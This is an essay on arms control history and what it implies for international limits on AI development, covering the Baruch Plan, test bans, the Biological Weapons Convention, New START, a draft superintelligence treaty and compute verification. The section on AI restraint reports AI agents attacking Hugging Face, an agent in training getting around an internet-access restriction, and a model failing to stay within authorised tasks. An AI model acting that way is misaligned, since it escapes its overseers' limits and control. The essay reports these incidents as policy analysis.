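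Some of their evidence is weak. They cite an American report of March 1946 as a case of people who saw that humanity might end and proposed limits on sovereignty. But the passages they quote are about destroying cities, and they acknowledge that these don't mention extinction. It can also sometimes be possible to live with a threat for a very long time. They cite the political scientist Joseph Nye's point that a yearly risk of 1 per cent can add up to only about 5 per cent over all future time if it keeps falling. For that, the risk would have to fall by about a fifth every year, and nobody has observed such a decline.

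*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, emphasises timing. A summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, explains that when the bomb was new and relatively easy to control, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. By the time most of them recognised the danger, the social arrangements that had formed around the bomb made it hard to remove. Each generation also gets most of the benefit of deterrence and passes much of the risk on to the next, which gives officials a selfish reason to live with the threat, whatever they assume about time.

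### The Baruch Plan, 1946

A March 1946 report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The group doubted that inspection alone would work. A national plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

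The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system came into operation.

The Soviet Union feared that it would have to open its mines and factories to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. It also expected the authority to answer to a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle how to enforce the ban. The Americans feared that they would give up their main counterweight to the Soviet army and that the Soviet Union would then build bombs secretly.

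The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Sears's explanation fits this case well, because each government feared the other more than it feared the bomb. According to the summary of the lock-in article, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, so a better plan probably would not have stopped him. But even more willing leaders would have had serious trouble with the order of the steps, because each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk first.

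### The Partial Test Ban, 1963

In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test in the Pacific made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and researchers later found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. Under growing public pressure, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and two months later set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

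Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over inspection. Instruments at the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Americans feared that the Soviet Union would improve its weapons through hidden tests, so they wanted to visit suspicious sites. The United States had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, would allow no more than three.

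In July 1963, negotiators left out underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. A rival can detect those explosions from outside the country by their radioactive debris or other signals, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

All three countries kept to the ban, and fallout in the air dropped. But they continued testing underground, and the United States ran more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

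The treaty protected people in other countries from fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. This fits Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation, because a danger that people could measure in their children's teeth became easier to ignore. The treaty is harder to explain by rivalry alone, since the two superpowers had nearly gone to war nine months earlier. It also counts against the strategist Colin Gray's claim that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible", which Deudney quotes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*.

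In 1996, states signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Boomerang*, which described growing pressure in both Russia and the United States to abandon the treaty.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. American officials thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a nuclear power, and worried that poorer countries could use them as a cheap means of mass killing. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and prohibits members from developing, making or keeping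 biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them because it considered biological weapons of little use. Checking would have been difficult anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that a state can divert civilian equipment to make biological weapons, and can develop them secretly far more cheaply than nuclear ones. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

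Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States was cheating too.

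The two superpowers agreed on the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, so in one sense it met Sears's condition for success. But nobody could check whether the Soviet Union complied, so it could easily sign the convention and then violate it. The violation did less damage than it might have, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The convention still had some value, since most members appear to have complied, although the US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes.

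### New START and the limits that remain

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Under these limits, both countries could still easily retaliate, so neither had to give up deterrence.

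Each side worried that the other might secretly load more warheads onto its missiles. Satellites can count silos but can't see inside a missile, so the treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, when inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile. The two countries also exchanged data about their forces twice a year.

The system worked for about nine years. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not respond to the offer before the treaty expired, according to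 the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

New START ended on 5 February 2026. When asked that day whether the United States and Russia had a temporary deal to keep its limits, Trump's press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge", according to TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found that the two arsenals were under no binding limits and that there were no active negotiations to set new ones.

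No treaty limits the number of nuclear weapons in the two largest arsenals, which together hold more than 10,500 warheads. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the two governments had no tacit understanding either. Some Cold War agreements survive, such as a 1971 accord on preventing accidental war, but these reduce the chance of a mistake without limiting the weapons. Other treaties still ban nuclear weapons in orbit and tests in the atmosphere. Only practical limits on numbers remain, such as money and factory capacity, and these will not hold for long if either government decides to load stored warheads onto its existing missiles.

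Trump wants the next treaty to include China. China refuses because it has only a fraction as many warheads as the United States or Russia, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). TRT World says China has about 600 warheads and is adding roughly 100 a year. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia says any talks must take account of the British and French arsenals, and that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

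Setting limits for three rivals is much harder than for two. Two states that want equality can agree on any number. But suppose each of three states wants as many warheads as the other two combined. Added together, their demands require the total to equal twice itself, which is possible only if nobody has any. The problem disappears if each state wants only enough weapons to retaliate, but the American demand to include China suggests that Washington also cares about how the arsenals compare.

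On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev declared the same in 1985 and agreed two years later to destroy a whole class of missiles. Such statements can therefore lead to arms reductions, but they do not limit any weapons by themselves.

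Deudney disagrees that this unravelling proves arms control a failure, and blames states for not persisting with measures that had reduced the danger. The record of New START mostly supports him, because the inspections stopped for reasons unrelated to whether they worked. Sears's theory also fits this record, since the war in Ukraine deepened the rivalry and China's growth upset the balance the treaty was based on.

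### What the successes shared

| Agreement | Could a rival detect cheating? | What could a secret cheat gain? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Probably, once the authority ran every plant | A nuclear monopoly | It never began |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes, from outside the country | Very little | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Only by luck or through a defector | Weapons its rivals had given up | The Soviet Union broke it |
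| New START | Yes, while inspections continued | Extra warheads, but no escape from retaliation | Largely, until it expired |

The test ban and New START held because each side had a good chance of catching the other cheating, and because a side that cheated unnoticed for a while would still have faced retaliation. Both treaties limited things the two governments could do without, which made them easier to accept but also meant that neither removed the danger of nuclear war.

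Four cases can't prove a general rule, and politics undermined New START despite its good verification. But the cases suggest that rivals can reach an agreement even when relations are terrible, as in 1963, if the agreement doesn't depend on trust. Sears is more helpful on why governments start or abandon such talks, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov are more helpful on why the resulting treaties leave so much of the danger.

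### Restraint in AI so far

Sears thought governments had mostly treated AI as a means to national supremacy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined 25 statements by government agencies, technical and scientific organisations, and the media, and found more varied views. Some statements described particular adversaries and justified extraordinary measures. Others described risks that ordinary regulation could prevent, and some presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a clear example of the first kind in September 2026, when he said that rushed rules would make America "lose the race to China", CBS News reported.

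On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement, to which Russia was not a party, resembles the test ban in that they gave up something neither much wanted. But it shares the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, because nobody can see from outside what software a rival's command centre uses. It also covers only that decision, so an AI system could still analyse radar data and wrongly report to a president that missiles were on their way.

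Companies have held back more than governments have. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, has a phrase in its title that Amodei used for his essay two months later. A letter can show that people want restraint, but it doesn't give companies a way to check on each other.

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

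On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It promised to resume only when confident it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in tests.

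These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But each company was responding to a danger it had found in its own systems, and it decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A company has a selfish reason to stop when the risk is more than it will accept for itself, so the pauses are weak evidence that one would stop for the sake of everyone else. The informal pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 also shows how suddenly such restraint can end.

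Since October, governments have talked more about AI but have set no limits on its development that a rival could check. Some specialists therefore propose something less ambitious. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, CBS News reports. This would avoid the problem of cheating, but it would cover only the risks that each country has its own reason to reduce, which leaves a large gap in the ten-state example.

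The lock-in article's summary gives a reason not to wait too long. It borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the research group discussed below, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, but if anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. One more rung always looks like a reasonable gamble to people who care mainly about the near future. Meanwhile, economies come to depend on AI, so stopping gets more expensive. The comparison assumes that there is a deadly top rung, which many AI researchers doubt.

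### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop developing more dangerous AI systems until people knew how to proceed safely, but could keep using existing ones.

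The draft forbids training a model with more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022, would have to go into a facility that inspectors could monitor. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

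This is much closer to the Baruch Plan than to the test ban. It would limit what both governments value most in the technology and give inspectors access to some of their most sensitive buildings. China might also find a freeze unfair, as the Soviet Union found the Baruch Plan in 1946, because the United States would start ahead. The United States' lead in AI is much smaller than its lead in atomic bombs was then, which could make a freeze easier for China to accept but harder for the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

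### What inspectors could check

AI chips are the best place to start, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could count new chips as they leave the factory and track where they go. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track, since there are millions of them and smugglers have moved some across borders.

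Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use so much electricity and cooling that satellites and power companies can often detect them. But detecting a data centre does not show whether its chips are running models for customers or training a forbidden one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check this. The chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. Later, the developer would give inspectors an account of the training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same records. To hide a large training run, a developer would have to invent a false account that produced exactly the same records, which should be very difficult. The method would require chip makers and data centres to cooperate, and inspectors would need to know where nearly all the chips were.

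A small secret site would be much harder to find. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. These figures give the time needed to reach the draft treaty's limit:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 calculations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

A thousand chips would use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than some ordinary factories use, so a state could hide them fairly easily. But a model at the limit would be far weaker than today's best systems.

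Better methods would make the hidden site more useful every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If this continued for four years, 1,000 chips could do what 64,000 had done at the start. The treaty's ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but inspectors could check it less than any other part, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors also can't easily detect a stolen copy of a finished model, which fits on a few hard drives.

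Verifying limits on AI would resemble New START in some respects and the Biological Weapons Convention in others. Large data centres are visible, like missile silos. Research and small experiments are more like biology, where the same people and equipment serve peaceful and dangerous purposes. An agreement that covered only large data centres would probably work for a few years, then become less reliable as dangerous systems needed fewer chips.

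### Whether a pause rewards the cheat

The most common objection to a pause is that honest countries would stop while a dishonest one carried on in secret and won. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this fear is reasonable. Cheating matters more for AI if the winner could dominate everyone else, since the other countries might have nothing left to deter it with.

The earlier example of two equal states shows how good verification would need to be. Each state gets 0.5 from a joint pause. Suppose one state cheats, and there is a chance q that the other finds out early enough to catch up. If it does, both race and the cheat gets 0.425 − 0.15C, where C is the cost of a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the cheat wins the contest and gets 0.85 − 0.15C. Cheating does not pay as long as

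q > (0.35 − 0.15C) / 0.425.

The same calculation can be done for a race that carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 per cent.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Detection needed if racing carries a 15 per cent risk | Detection needed if racing carries a 5 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 95% |
| 1 | 47% | 84% |
| 2 | 12% | 74% |
| 3 | None | 63% |

Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. A moderate chance of discovery can deter a government that takes the danger seriously, and the danger alone may be enough, in which case the states are in a trust game. But verification has to be very good if a government thinks the race is fairly safe, and the governments least worried about AI are also the most likely to cheat.

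Supporters of a pause can add that critics should compare it with an open race, in which the same dishonest rival would use all its chips. Under a treaty, that rival could use only what it managed to hide, and would struggle to hire experts or buy equipment without attracting attention. An honest country with a good lead could probably tolerate a rival's small secret project for a while.

This reply depends on discovering violations in time. If a hidden system suddenly became able to improve itself, a delay of a few weeks could be too long. False alarms could also end the pause. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly accused the other and withdrew, the pause would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

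A treaty also has to specify what happens to a government that cheats. Baruch wanted punishment that no great power could veto, but no one could impose that on the United States or China today without risking a war. The most believable penalty is that the other side would start racing again, which deters only a government that prefers the pause to a race.
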